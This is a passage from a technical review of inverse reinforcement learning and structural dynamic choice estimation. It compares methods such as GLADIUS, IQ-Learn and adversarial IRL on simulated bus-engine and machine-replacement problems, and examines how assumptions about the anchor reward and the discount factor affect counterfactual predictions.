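Here Q and V are the values of the policy under evaluation, without entropy, and w(s,a) is the policy's discounted visits to a state-action pair relative to how often that pair appears in the records. The second average corrects errors in the values, and the third accounts for the reward also being an estimate. After these corrections, the remaining error consists of products and squares of the separate errors. It is negligible if, for example, each of them shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) with n trajectories, which many flexible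 methods can achieve.

This method does not square the TD error either. But w is hard to estimate, and some of the methods that van der Laan and colleagues suggest are minimax, so estimating w may again require an inner maximisation.

In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy, and from 0.064 to 0.009 for an agent that reoptimises after losing some of its actions. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 97% and 94% of the runs, respectively. With 2,500 trajectories, these figures fell to 94% and 90%, so the intervals can be somewhat too narrow in smaller samples.

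They also reanalysed two older studies. One covers 731 episodes of acute illness among employed people, who decide each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. With β = 0.90, banning visits in the first three days would reduce the discounted number of visits by 0.225 per episode (interval 0.198 to 0.251). The other covers the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. Removing sterilisation as an option would change discounted births by only −0.006 (interval −0.018 to 0.006), mostly because couples would switch to temporary contraception.

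In both applications, the agents' discounted reward rises when a ban removes one of their options. This reward counts r but leaves out the taste shocks, which are why people sometimes choose actions with a low r. With the shocks included, losing an option can never make an agent better off in this model.

The intervals are also computed as if β were known. If working without seeing a doctor has a reward of zero, the estimated reward for staying at home without a visit on the first day of illness is 0.18 at β = 0.90, with an interval that includes zero. At β = 0.99 it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37. The evidence for a preference for staying at home therefore depends on the assumed value of β.

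### Choosing the smallest reward

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose the reward that fits the policy and has the smallest average square over the states and actions the agent visits in the long run. Exactly one reward meets both conditions, and they use no known reward to find it.

In the machine example, their criterion gives a reward of 0.25 for keeping a good machine and −1.05 for replacing it, and −0.34 for keeping a worn machine and 0.25 for replacing it. The owner again seems to enjoy replacing worn machines. Belomestny and colleagues state that the criterion selects a representative reward but does not identify the true one, so it is a convention in the earlier section's sense. The choice also depends on how often the agent visits each state, so the estimates will generally differ for two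 agents with the same true reward in different environments.

The convention of choosing the smallest reward has a statistical advantage. Finding that reward means removing from log π the part that can be written as a shaping term, which is an orthogonal projection. This projection cannot make an error larger, so the bound for the exact calculation has no factor of 1/(1−β).

If the agent's Q-function has about m derivatives in d state variables, the squared error shrinks like N^(−2m/(2m+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With m = 2, halving the squared error takes about 3 times as much data for two state variables, 11 times for ten, and 11,600 times for fifty. A matching lower bound shows that no estimator can achieve a better rate over all such problems, even if the shaping term is fixed in advance. Kang and colleagues give a 1/√N rate for GLADIUS, which is consistent with this bound because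 it applies to the parameters of a fixed class that contains the true Q.

The exact projection requires P and the long-run frequencies. Without them, the calculation needs the square of an expected next-state value, which brings back the double-sampling problem. Belomestny and colleagues solve this with auxiliary variables that change faster than the main estimate. One of these is a regression of the next state's value on the current state and action, like ζ in GLADIUS. The bound for this computable version contains the factor 1/(1−β)⁴, which is 10,000 when β is 0.9.

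### Matching frequencies

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for a Q-function whose policy visits states and takes actions as often as the recorded agent does. It defines the reward through the Bellman equation, as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − βE[V_Q(s') | s,a]. Putting this into the earlier likelihood formula gives an objective in Q alone:

E[ Σₜ βᵗ ( Q(sₜ,aₜ) − βV_Q(sₜ₊₁) ) ] − E[ V_Q(s₀) ].

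The values cancel again, leaving the discounted log-likelihood, which is behavioural cloning. IQ-Learn differs by adding a penalty on the reward. If the penalty is the average squared reward and its weight is very small, the result is close to the reward of Belomestny and colleagues, with discounted frequencies in place of long-run ones. Computing the square from single next states would introduce the double-sampling bias.

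Kang and colleagues object that a Q-function found by matching frequencies may not satisfy the Bellman equation, so computing a reward from it is invalid. To see what matching leaves open, take the Bellman error of the fitted Q under the true reward and add it up along trajectories:

E[ Σₜ βᵗ × Bellman error ] = E[ Σₜ βᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π_Q(aₜ|sₜ) ) ] − E[ V_Q(s₀) ].

If the policy is correct, the first term on the right-hand side is the agent's true expected return, including entropy. The average Bellman error is therefore zero whenever the fitted value of the starting state is correct on average. This is only one condition on the average, but the level of Q must be correct in every state.

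In the machine example, suppose both states have a value of −34.35. The owner's policy then fits exactly, and the average Bellman error over the records is zero. But the error is 0.54 for keeping a good machine and −1.05 for replacing a worn one. The resulting reward is again higher for replacing a worn machine than for keeping it.

The objection is right about the true reward but overstates the problem with the calculation. Any Q satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward computed from it, and if its policy is also correct, that reward differs from the true one only by shaping. IQ-Learn therefore satisfies the equation but lacks an anchor, meaning a known reward for one action in each state, which would determine the shaping. An analyst who has this anchor can pass IQ-Learn's policy to GenPQR, which does not use IQ-Learn's reward.

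### Training a discriminator

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a classifier called a discriminator to distinguish the agent's recorded behaviour from that of a fitted policy. The policy learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the agent's. The method requires a simulator or a learned transition model to generate the policy's trajectories.

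The discriminator's score has the form R(s,a) + βΦ(s') − Φ(s), where R is the candidate reward and Φ is a shaping potential. When the learned policy matches the agent's, the best score is log π(a|s). If taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, solving for R gives log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − βΦ(s'), which is the general form of a reward that fits the agent's policy.

When transitions are random, the same score must equal log π(a|s) for every possible next state, so Φ must be equal in all of them. For example, a good machine that the owner keeps may stay good or wear out, so Φ(good) must equal Φ(worn). R is then log π plus a constant, and the method returns the reward of an agent that ignores the future. This is why, as Kang and colleagues note, the recovery proof covers only deterministic transitions, and even there it recovers the reward only up to shaping. Making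 R depend on the state alone can remove that ambiguity, but only if the true reward also depends on the state alone.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* tested the method with an R that depends only on the state, on a problem whose true reward depends on the action. The correlation between the estimated and true rewards was −0.01. It rose to 0.72 when GenPQR took the policy from the same adversarial training and added the anchor. GenPQR reached 0.81 with a policy from plain behavioural cloning, so the adversarial training was no help even for obtaining the policy.

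### The methods side by side

| Method | What it does with the Bellman equation | Needs a transition model? | What makes the reward unique | Guarantee or main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested fixed point | solves it for every trial reward | yes | assumed form of the reward | error like 1/√N; needs a value for every state |
| Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning | improves a policy inside a fitted model | yes | assumed form of the reward | global convergence for linear rewards |
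| Constrained estimation | requires it to hold at the end of the search | yes | assumed form of the reward | same estimate as the nested fixed point |
| Hotz and Miller | makes it linear with the estimated policy | yes | assumed form of the reward | error like 1/√N; no repeated solving |
| Adusumilli and Eckardt | estimates the linear version by TD methods | no | assumed form of the reward | reliable only for linear value functions |
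| GenPQR | solves a linear version by regression | no | known average reward in each state | finite-sample bound; needs near-completeness |
| Debiased inference | corrects estimates from the linear version | no, for policy values | nothing needed to compare policies | valid intervals in large samples |
| Least-squares choice | picks the smallest reward that satisfies it | no, in the computable version | a convention | best possible rate for the exact version |
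| IQ-Learn | uses it to define the reward from Q | no | penalty on the reward | reward right only up to shaping |
| Adversarial method | builds shaping into the discriminator | yes, or a simulator | state-only reward | recovery only with deterministic transitions |
| GLADIUS | penalises squared violations at the anchor | no | known anchor reward | error like 1/√N for a fixed class containing the true Q |

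## How accurately are rewards recovered in experiments?

Measuring the error in an estimated reward requires knowing the true reward, so the experiments use simulated agents. Kang and colleagues simulate a bus manager who resembles Zurcher and compare GLADIUS with five other methods.

### The bus simulation

Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Keeping an engine costs an amount equal to its mileage, and replacing it costs 5. If the manager keeps the engine, mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, up to 20. If he replaces it, mileage returns to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and the manager follows the softmax policy. He keeps 91% of engines at mileage 1, 46% at mileage 3 and 10% at mileage 5, so buses rarely go far beyond mileage 5.

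Each trajectory follows one bus for 100 periods, starting at mileage 1. Kang and colleagues generate between 50 and 5,000 trajectories, fit each method to 80% of them and compute its error on the rest. The error is the gap between the estimated and true rewards as a percentage of the true reward, averaged over all held-out rows. GLADIUS represents Q with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 10 units.

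The table gives the average percentage error over 20 repetitions (100 bootstrap repetitions for Rust's method and maximum likelihood), with standard errors in brackets.

| Trajectories | GLADIUS | Rust's method | Maximum likelihood | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 (1.28) | 3.62 (1.70) | 3.62 (1.74) | 4.92 (1.20) | 80.55 (12.82) | 114.13 (26.60) |
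| 250 | 0.84 (0.51) | 1.37 (0.77) | 1.10 (0.78) | 3.65 (1.00) | 72.04 (13.21) | 112.86 (27.31) |
| 500 | 0.55 (0.20) | 0.90 (0.56) | 0.84 (0.59) | 3.13 (0.86) | 71.92 (12.44) | 113.27 (25.54) |
| 1,000 | 0.52 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.49) | 0.64 (0.48) | 1.55 (0.46) | 72.17 (12.11) | 112.98 (24.12) |
| 2,500 | 0.13 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.22) | 0.62 (0.35) | – | 62.61 (10.75) | 111.77 (23.99) |
| 5,000 | 0.12 (0.06) | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.26) | – | 46.45 (8.22) | 119.18 (22.55) |

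"Maximum likelihood" is the inverse reinforcement learning method of Zeng and colleagues. Kang and colleagues gave this method and Rust's the true transition probabilities and the linear form of both costs, so they call these two methods "oracle" baselines. SAmQ, which Geng and colleagues published in 2023, groups similar states before solving the Bellman equation. Its code ran out of memory at 2,500 trajectories.

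With up to 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS leads the two oracle methods by less than their standard errors, but with 2,500 its lead is clear. This is surprising, because a flexible method should not beat methods that start from the correct formula and the exact transitions. Kang and colleagues attribute it to uneven data: most rows have mileages 1 to 5, where the oracle methods are slightly less accurate. This describes where the errors are but doesn't explain them, because maximum likelihood in a correct model uses the data efficiently in large samples, however uneven the visits are. A better explanation is that GLADIUS uses information that the oracle methods lack.

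### The replacement cost is known in advance

The anchor action for GLADIUS in these simulations is almost certainly replacement, as in Kang's lecture note, and the estimates are consistent with this. With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS's estimate of the reward for replacement is within 0.013 of −5 at every mileage, including mileage 10, where the held-out data contain only ten replacements. Rust's method and maximum likelihood, which must estimate the replacement cost, give 5.033 and 5.043.

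The average error includes the replacement rows, where GLADIUS is scored on a number it received as an input. With 1,000 trajectories, these rows make up 43% of the held-out rows that Kang and colleagues list by mileage (8,673 of 19,997).

Kang and colleagues also print the estimated rewards at each mileage for 50 and 1,000 trajectories, so the remaining rows can be scored separately. For each sample size, the table shows the average percentage error, first weighting each mileage by how often the manager keeps an engine there, then weighting mileages 1 to 10 equally. The first column for each sample size differs from the previous table, presumably because the printed estimates come from single fits.

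| | 50 trajectories: all rows | Keeping only | Keeping, equal weights | 1,000 trajectories: all rows | Keeping only | Keeping, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLADIUS | 3.5 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 2.7 |
| Rust's method | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maximum likelihood | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

With 50 trajectories, GLADIUS has a lower average error than Rust's method when all rows are included, but a higher one when the replacement rows are left out (6.2% versus 3.5%). With 1,000 trajectories, GLADIUS has the lower error even without the replacement rows.

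Knowing the replacement cost also helps to estimate the running cost. The curvature of the likelihood at the true costs gives the expected sampling error of Rust's method. With 1,000 trajectories, 800 of them used for fitting, this implies an average error of about 0.56% over all rows, not far from the reported 0.71%. If Rust's method were also given the replacement cost of 5, it would only have to estimate the slope of the running cost, and the expected error would fall to about 0.18%. The same calculation gives about 0.8% for 50 trajectories, 0.11% for 2,500 and 0.08% for 5,000. GLADIUS has a larger error than this at each of these sizes, so its lead over the oracle methods probably comes from the anchor.

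With 2,500 trajectories, GLADIUS still comes close to the best result an analyst could get with the exact transitions and the linear formula, even though it uses neither.

### Mileages that buses rarely reach

GLADIUS looks worse in the equal-weights columns because its network extrapolates poorly. With 50 trajectories, it estimates the reward for keeping an engine at mileage 5 as −4.88, close to the true value of −5. The estimate then falls by about 1.76 per unit of mileage instead of 1, reaching −13.7 at mileage 10, where the true value is −10. These errors barely affect the reported average because the held-out data contain only four cases of keeping an engine at mileage 6, one at mileage 7 and none beyond that. Rust's method estimates −9.65 at mileage 10, because a straight line fitted at low mileages also holds at high ones.

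Kang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but defend the weighting. They argue that the aim is to find the reward that explains the agent's behaviour, so errors should count in the states the agent visits. That is reasonable for explaining past behaviour, but when predicting the effect of a change, errors matter in the states the agent would visit after the change.

If the replacement cost doubles to 10, solving the soft Bellman equation again with the true rewards gives a keeping rate of 22% at mileage 6, up from 4%. The GLADIUS estimates from 50 trajectories give 13%. At mileage 7, the true rate would be 9% and the predicted rate is 2%. The manager would run his buses into the mileage range where the old records contain the least information about running costs, and GLADIUS would underestimate how far he runs them.

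### Why cloning and IQ-Learn score so badly

An estimator that returned zero for every reward would have an error of 100%. IQ-Learn does worse than this, and behavioural cloning does not do much better, because neither determines the level of Q in each state. If we compute rewards from the manager's exact policy and give every state a value of zero, the rewards are the logs of the action probabilities. Their average error over the rows listed for 1,000 trajectories is about 88%. Behavioural cloning could therefore recover the policy perfectly and still have a larger error than the 72% in the table.

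The effect of sample size supports the same conclusion. Error from limited data shrinks roughly tenfold when the data grow a hundredfold, but between 50 and 5,000 trajectories, IQ-Learn's error does not shrink and cloning's error falls by less than half.

Giving a cloned policy the same anchor as GLADIUS removes most of the error. Since a replacement always leads to mileage 1, the anchor calculation reduces to

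r(s, keep) = log[ π(keep|s) / π(replace|s) ] − 5 − 0.95 log π(replace|1) + 0.95 A(s),

where A(s) is the average of log π(replace|s') over the next four mileages. The simplest possible cloning is to count how often the manager replaces at each mileage. Using only the counts from the 200 held-out trajectories, the formula gives −0.96, −2.00, −3.02, −4.07 and −4.93 for mileages 1 to 5, where the truth is −1 to −5. The average error over all rows is 1.8%.

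This calculation uses the true transition probabilities, although an analyst could also estimate those by counting. The reported figure for GLADIUS, with 200 trajectories for fitting and 50 held out, is 0.84%. Its advantage over counting probably comes from its network, which makes similar predictions at neighbouring mileages and so pools their data. A smooth classifier would also pool them, so settling how much GLADIUS adds would require comparing it with a method that fits a classifier first and applies the anchor afterwards, such as GenPQR. Neither Kang and colleagues nor the published GenPQR experiments make this comparison.

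### Adding irrelevant variables

In a harder version, the state also contains between 2 and 100 extra variables, each a random whole number from −10 to 10 that changes every period. They affect neither the costs nor the mileage, but this information is not given to the methods as input. Every run uses 1,000 trajectories.

| Extra variables | GLADIUS | SAmQ | Behavioural cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
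| 2 | 1.24 (0.45) | 1.79 (0.37) | 150.9 (29.1) | 112.0 (14.8) |
| 5 | 2.51 (1.19) | 2.77 (0.58) | 171.1 (37.3) | 192.2 (19.2) |
| 20 | 6.07 (3.25) | – | 180.0 (33.7) | 180.1 (15.6) |
| 50 | 9.76 (3.68) | – | 205.1 (35.3) | 282.2 (25.2) |
| 100 | 11.35 (4.24) | – | 288.8 (42.9) | 321.1 (23.1) |

Kang and colleagues stress that the error of GLADIUS rises only to about 11% with 100 variables, which give about 10¹³⁰ possible states. This is a real advantage over methods that compute a value for every state, which could not run on a problem this large. But the problem is easier than the number of states makes it seem, because the network has to learn to ignore 100 inputs and has 80,000 rows to learn from. Real records usually contain variables that persist from one period to the next and do affect costs, and these simulations do not show how well GLADIUS handles them.

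The average error of 11% may also understate the error on the other rows, which is about 20% if the replacement rows again contribute almost nothing to the average.

These simulations also provide little evidence about the correction for double-sampling bias, because the next mileage after a replacement is certain. Running the bus simulation without ζ in the loss would show whether the correction helps with limited data.

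### Imitating game-playing agents

Kang and colleagues also test their claim that behavioural cloning works better when the aim is only to imitate. They use three standard control tasks: landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander), balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-part pendulum (Acrobot). The experts are publicly available agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers train each method on 1 to 15 expert trajectories for 5,000 epochs, then test it over 100 episodes.

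The score is the method's total reward as a percentage of the expert's average. A higher percentage is better in Lunar Lander, but a lower one is better in Acrobot because its rewards are negative. The brackets contain standard deviations over the 100 episodes. Cartpole is not in the table because all three methods scored exactly 100% with any number of trajectories.

| Trajectories | Lunar Lander: GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Cloning | Acrobot: GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
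|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107.30 (10.44) | 83.78 (22.25) | 103.38 (13.78) | 103.67 (32.78) | 103.47 (55.44) | 100.56 (26.71) |
| 3 | 106.64 (11.11) | 102.44 (20.66) | 104.46 (11.57) | 102.19 (22.69) | 101.28 (37.51) | 101.25 (36.42) |
| 7 | 101.10 (16.28) | 104.91 (13.98) | 105.99 (10.20) | 100.67 (22.30) | 100.58 (30.09) | 98.08 (24.27) |
| 10 | 104.46 (13.65) | 105.13 (13.83) | 107.01 (10.75) | 99.07 (20.58) | 101.10 (30.40) | 97.75 (16.67) |
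| 15 | 106.11 (10.65) | 106.51 (14.10) | 107.42 (10.45) | 96.50 (18.53) | 95.34 (26.92) | 95.33 (15.42) |

Cloning has a better average than GLADIUS in eight of the fifteen comparisons and ties with it in five. GLADIUS leads in the other two, which are Lunar Lander with one and with three trajectories. Kang and colleagues nevertheless write that cloning "consistently outperforms" their method.

Most of the gaps are also too small to mean much. Dividing each standard deviation by 10 gives the standard error of an average over 100 episodes. Only two differences between GLADIUS and cloning exceed twice their standard error, both on Lunar Lander, where GLADIUS does better with one trajectory and cloning does better with seven. The standard deviations cover only the variation between episodes, and training the same network again could change the averages further.

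The tasks are probably too easy to reveal differences between the methods. A cloned policy trained on a single trajectory roughly matches the expert, so small mistakes do not seem to lead it into unfamiliar states where it fails. The results are consistent with imitation being the easier problem, but they add little to the theoretical argument for this.

### Tests by EconIRL

The EconIRL software library contains its own version of GLADIUS, which produced less favourable results in tests on simulated data. EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement* (2026) uses 20 mileage bins, a running cost of 0.01 per bin, a replacement cost of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95. Each of three replications has 500 buses and 80 periods.

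| Method | Running cost (true: 0.01) | Replacement cost (true: 2) | Error in policy | Regret | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's method | 0.012 | 2.011 | 0.0075 | 0.0007 | 4.2 |
| GLADIUS | 0.029 | 2.031 | 0.0095 | 0.0773 | 32.7 |
| Adversarial method | 0.020 | 2.034 | 0.0528 | 0.0251 | 132.5 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.016 | 1.519 | 0.0420 | 0.4733 | 1.9 |

GLADIUS fits the policy almost as well as Rust's method, measured by total variation distance from the true choice probabilities. But its regret, the welfare lost by acting on the recovered model, is about 100 times as large. When EconIRL changes a payoff, changes the transitions or penalises an action, GLADIUS's regret stays between 0.05 and 0.08, while that of Rust's method stays below 0.001.

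The estimated running cost is almost three times the true one, but both are so small that the error in reward at bin 10 is only 0.19. The reward is linear and there are only 20 states, which suits Rust's method and leaves little for a neural network to improve.

It is also unclear how closely this test matches the method of Kang and colleagues. EconIRL does not report whether it supplied an anchor reward. A later version of EconIRL's *Bus engine replacement* lists GLADIUS among the methods that use the transition probabilities, although the original algorithm does not use them. But EconIRL's *Fleet maintenance (multi-component bus engine replacement)*, which covers a problem with 216 states, lists GLADIUS as using no transition probabilities and recovering no reward that would carry over to a changed environment.

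In this bus problem, a replaced bus lands at random in one of the three lowest bins, so there is some double-sampling bias to correct. But the running cost is so low that the values of those bins differ by only about 0.1, so without the correction the squared TD error would be off by less than 0.003.

A second test follows the anchor design more closely. EconIRL's *High-State Example* has 21 states, and the networks receive each one as a list of 64 numbers. The true reward is a weighted sum of four features, and GLADIUS is given the reward of one action in every state. The fitted policy has a total variation distance of 0.037 from the true one. The normalised root mean squared error is 0.420 for the state values and 0.571 for the reward computed as Q − βζ, where zero would be perfect. When EconIRL fits the four weights to the differences between actions in the estimated reward, the error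 falls to 0.198.

So the known reward did not give GLADIUS the right level in this test, although in theory it should. EconIRL's *Simulation Study* reports the same failure on a larger version of the problem, but also reports that the policy, Q and the four-feature reward "recover reasonably". The value is the log-sum of Q, so it is hard to see how Q can be about right when the value is wrong, unless the checks scale the errors differently. The failure could come from the method, from EconIRL's implementation or from too little training. Running Kang and colleagues' code on the same data would help show which.

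In EconIRL's *Simulation Study* of IQ-Learn, which used 160,000 rows from 21 states and 3 actions, the policy passed the check with a distance of 0.041 against a limit of 0.05, but the reward failed with an error of 0.381 against a limit of 0.1. As with GLADIUS, a good fit to behaviour came with a poor estimate of the reward. The two designs differ, so these figures cannot be used to rank the methods.

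All experiments in EconIRL's *Simulation Studies* use simulated data, as do Kang and colleagues' reward experiments. In real records the true reward is unobserved, so nobody could compute a percentage error. An analyst could instead fit the reward to records from before a known change, such as a rise in engine prices, and check whether it predicts people's choices afterwards.

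## What goes wrong when an assumption about the agent is false?

In the simulations, the manager followed the softmax rule, and the analyst had the right discount factor and anchor reward. With records of real people, any of these assumptions could be false, and the analyst could not tell from the loss. The anchor equation has a solution for any assumed anchor rewards and any discount factor below 1, so two anchors will have the same loss on new rows, however many rows there are. Kang and colleagues call the anchor assumption strong, and Rawat and Rust warn that if it is wrong, the rewards will be wrong even though the model fits behaviour perfectly.

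### A replacement cost that is wrong in one state

Take the two-state machine again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and an owner who keeps good machines 80% of the time and worn ones 40% of the time. Suppose the supplier takes 2 off the price when the owner replaces a worn machine, so replacement costs 5 for a good machine and 3 for a worn one. The analyst doesn't know about the price cut and assumes 5 in both states.

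The anchor equation still gives a value of −33.91 for a good machine, but the true value of a worn one is

V(worn) = −3 + 0.511 − 0.9 × 33.906 = −33.00,

where the analyst gets −35.00. A worn machine is really worth 0.90 more than a good one, because its owner can replace it cheaply. The true rewards for keeping are

r(good, keep) = −0.223 − 33.906 + 0.9 × 33.455 = −4.02
r(worn, keep) = −0.916 − 33.004 + 0.9 × 33.004 = −4.22

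The analyst's estimates are −3.12 and −4.42. So wear adds only 0.20 to the monthly running cost, but the analyst thinks it adds 1.30.

If the assumed cost were 2 too high in both states, every reward would be 2 too low, but the analyst would still correctly predict the effect of a surcharge of known size or of a change in how machines wear out. For a change in wear, the harm comes from an error that differs between states. To see this, suppose good machines stop wearing out. Keeping and replacing a good machine then both lead to a good machine, so the future cancels and the log-odds of keeping it are the difference between the two immediate rewards:

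estimate: −3.12 + 5 = 1.88, so the owner keeps it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.88) = 0.87
truth: −4.02 + 5 = 0.98, so the owner keeps it with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.98) = 0.73

The analyst predicts that the owner will keep good machines more often than before, but the owner keeps them less often. One reason to keep a good machine was that it might wear out and qualify for the lower price, and that reason no longer applies.

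The table shows keeping rates, with the good state first, for this change and two others.

| Change | Predicted, assuming a cost of 5 in both states | True |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
| Replacing costs 1 more | 90%, 56% | 90%, 56% |
| Replacing costs 20% more | 90%, 56% | 91%, 51% |
| Good machines stop wearing out | 87%, 28% | 73%, 52% |

An analyst who suspects a price cut but doesn't know its size can still bound the rate of keeping a good machine that no longer wears out. The log-odds of keeping it are 1.88 minus 0.45 times the price cut, so a cut between 0 and 2 gives a keeping rate between 73% and 87%. Any cut above 1.10 puts the rate below the recorded 80%. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study bounds of this kind in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, because data on dynamic choices determine only a narrow set of predictions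 exactly.

### Which predictions does the anchor affect?

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a formula that shows how an error in the anchor spreads. Let e(s) be the error in the assumed anchor reward, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities after action a. The error in the reward of action a is then A_a e, where

A_a = (I − βP_a)(I − βP_anchor)⁻¹.

For the machine, this works out as

error in r(good, keep) = 1.45 e(good) − 0.45 e(worn)
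error in r(worn, keep) = 0.90 e(good) + 0.10 e(worn)

The coefficients in each line add up to 1, so an error common to both states passes through unchanged. In the example, e is 0 for the good state and −2 for the worn one, which gives errors of 0.90 and −0.20.

These errors don't affect behaviour in the old environment, because together they form a shaping term. In a new environment they are harmless only if they still form one. When good machines stop wearing out, the first line becomes e(good) alone, so the error would have to be 0 to be harmless. It is still 0.90, the gap between the log-odds of 1.88 and 0.98.

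The general condition covers changes to the rewards as well. Suppose the change multiplies the vector of anchor rewards by a matrix H_anchor and the rewards of action a by H_a, and let Ã_a be the new version of A_a. Then the anchor has no effect on predicted behaviour exactly when

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_anchor for every other action a.

The condition contains no rewards, so an analyst can check it before estimating any. It holds when every reward is multiplied by the same number, or when a surcharge of known size is added, as in the earlier examples. It generally fails when the transitions change or when the reward of only one action changes by a percentage. Predictions that give one group the preferences of another are also rarely safe, although researchers have used them to study differences between generations of workers.

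Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost of replacing a bus engine might vary with the old engine's mileage, the records do not determine how Zurcher would respond to a wage rise that increased all replacement costs by 10%. Rust's demand curve for engines therefore depends on his assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage. Similarly, most published predictions about more volatile markets are unique only because the reward is assumed to have a particular form.

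Predicting welfare is harder than predicting behaviour. If every reward for the machine doubled, predictions based on the false anchor would still be right about how often the machine is kept. But they would undervalue a worn machine by 2 before the change and by 4 afterwards, so the predicted change in the owner's welfare would be off by 2.

Researchers often have to assume a value for the anchor because the true figure is unavailable. In a simulation by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, a firm decides when to enter and leave a market. The analyst must fix its running costs, its entry costs or the scrap value of its equipment, often at zero. If running costs are set to zero, the business looks too profitable, so the estimated entry cost has to be too high to explain why firms don't enter more often, and the estimated scrap value too high to explain why they sometimes leave. A subsidy that pays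 a percentage of the entry cost then looks larger than it is, and the model exaggerates its effect on turnover and welfare. If the scrap value is set to zero instead, the estimated entry cost can be negative, and the subsidy's predicted effect can have the wrong sign.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same problem in real data on American farmland. An earlier study by Scott had assumed that some costs of switching land between crops and other uses were zero. They added the resale prices of fields, which they treated as a measure of the value function, and rejected that assumption. The model predicts the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with or without the assumption, but the two versions predict opposite responses to a rise in replanting costs, which resembles a tax on fertiliser.

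Resale prices provide information about V that choices do not. In the machine example, they would show that a worn machine is worth more than a good one, provided the buyer also gets the lower replacement price. But using them requires assumptions about the market, and if one of these is false, the analyst could reject a correct anchor.

Experiments offer another way to check a fitted model. Rawat and Rust describe two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee and colleagues (2026), in which a model fitted to a control group accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. Lee and colleagues studied readers of serialised fiction and set the reward for quitting the story to zero as the anchor. This is easier to defend than most anchors, but the reward for quitting may still vary, since a reader who quits at a cliffhanger may feel worse than one who quits at the end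 of a plot.

### The discount factor is also an assumption

The machine's records fit any discount factor from 0 up to 1. With replacement costing 5 in both states, the anchor calculation gives

r(good, keep) = −3.61 + 0.55β
r(worn, keep) = −5.41 + 1.10β

With β = 0.5, the rewards are −3.34 and −4.86, compared with −3.12 and −4.42 for β = 0.9. An impatient owner cares less about having a good machine next month, so the running cost has to be higher to explain why that owner replaces worn machines so often.

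| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for keeping (good, worn) | −3.61, −5.41 | −3.34, −4.86 | −3.12, −4.42 |
| Keeping rates, as recorded | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% | 80%, 40% |
| Keeping rates if replacing costs 1 more | 92%, 64% | 91%, 60% | 90%, 56% |
| Keeping rates if good machines stop wearing out | 80%, 40% | 84%, 37% | 87%, 28% |

The third row shows that an error in β can affect the prediction for a surcharge, although an error in the anchor cannot. Among owners of worn machines, the predicted keeping rate ranges from 56% to 64%.

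*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) reports that most applied studies set the discount factor β between 0.9 and 0.99. Studies that estimate β often get lower values, so the convention may overstate how patient people are.

### What would reveal the discount factor?

To learn the discount factor β, an analyst needs to see people respond to something that changes their future rewards but not their current ones. Abbring and Daljord (2020), in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, turn this idea into an equation. To use it, the analyst has to know the anchor rewards and the difference between the rewards of two state-action pairs, which is zero in the simplest case.

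For the machine, subtracting the two formulas above gives the extra running cost of a worn machine as 1.79 − 0.55β. If the owner's accounts show that this extra cost is 1.30, then β is about 0.9. Unlike the anchor assumption, an assumption about the extra cost can conflict with the records. For example, if the analyst assumed that both kinds of machine cost the same to run, the equation would give β = 3.26, which is impossible.

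The general equation needs the value w(s) of always taking the anchor action, counting only the payment −log π(a_s|s) each month. It solves

w(s) = −log π(a_s|s) + β E[ w(s') | s, a_s ].

Suppose the anchor reward is zero everywhere and action a has the same reward in states s₁ and s₂. Write L(s) for the log-odds of a against the anchor action, and D(s) for the expected next w after a minus the expected next w after the anchor action. Then

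L(s₁) − L(s₂) = β [ D(s₁) − D(s₂) ].

We can compute the left-hand side directly from the policy. The right-hand side is β times the difference in future value between the two states. But w also depends on β, so the two sides may be equal at more than one value of β. Abbring and Daljord prove that the set of solutions is finite if we exclude values near 1, but it may contain several. With an action that resets the state, such as replacement, there is only one solution.

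In 2002, Magnac and Thesmar gave a restriction that leads to a single answer if the states differ enough in what they offer. Their equation has −log π(a_s|s) in place of w, so the right-hand side is linear in β. However, the restriction is a stranger assumption. It requires the difference in value between two plans to be the same in the two states. The first plan is to take action a now and the anchor action next month, and the second is to take the anchor action in both months. Both plans allow free choice afterwards.

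That difference mixes immediate rewards with discounted future ones, so it is hard to think of evidence for an assumption about it. Abbring and Daljord note that applied studies often cite Magnac and Thesmar's theorem when their assumption is about immediate rewards, which the theorem doesn't cover. For the machine, the two assumptions coincide because a replacement costs the same in both states and leads to the same next state.

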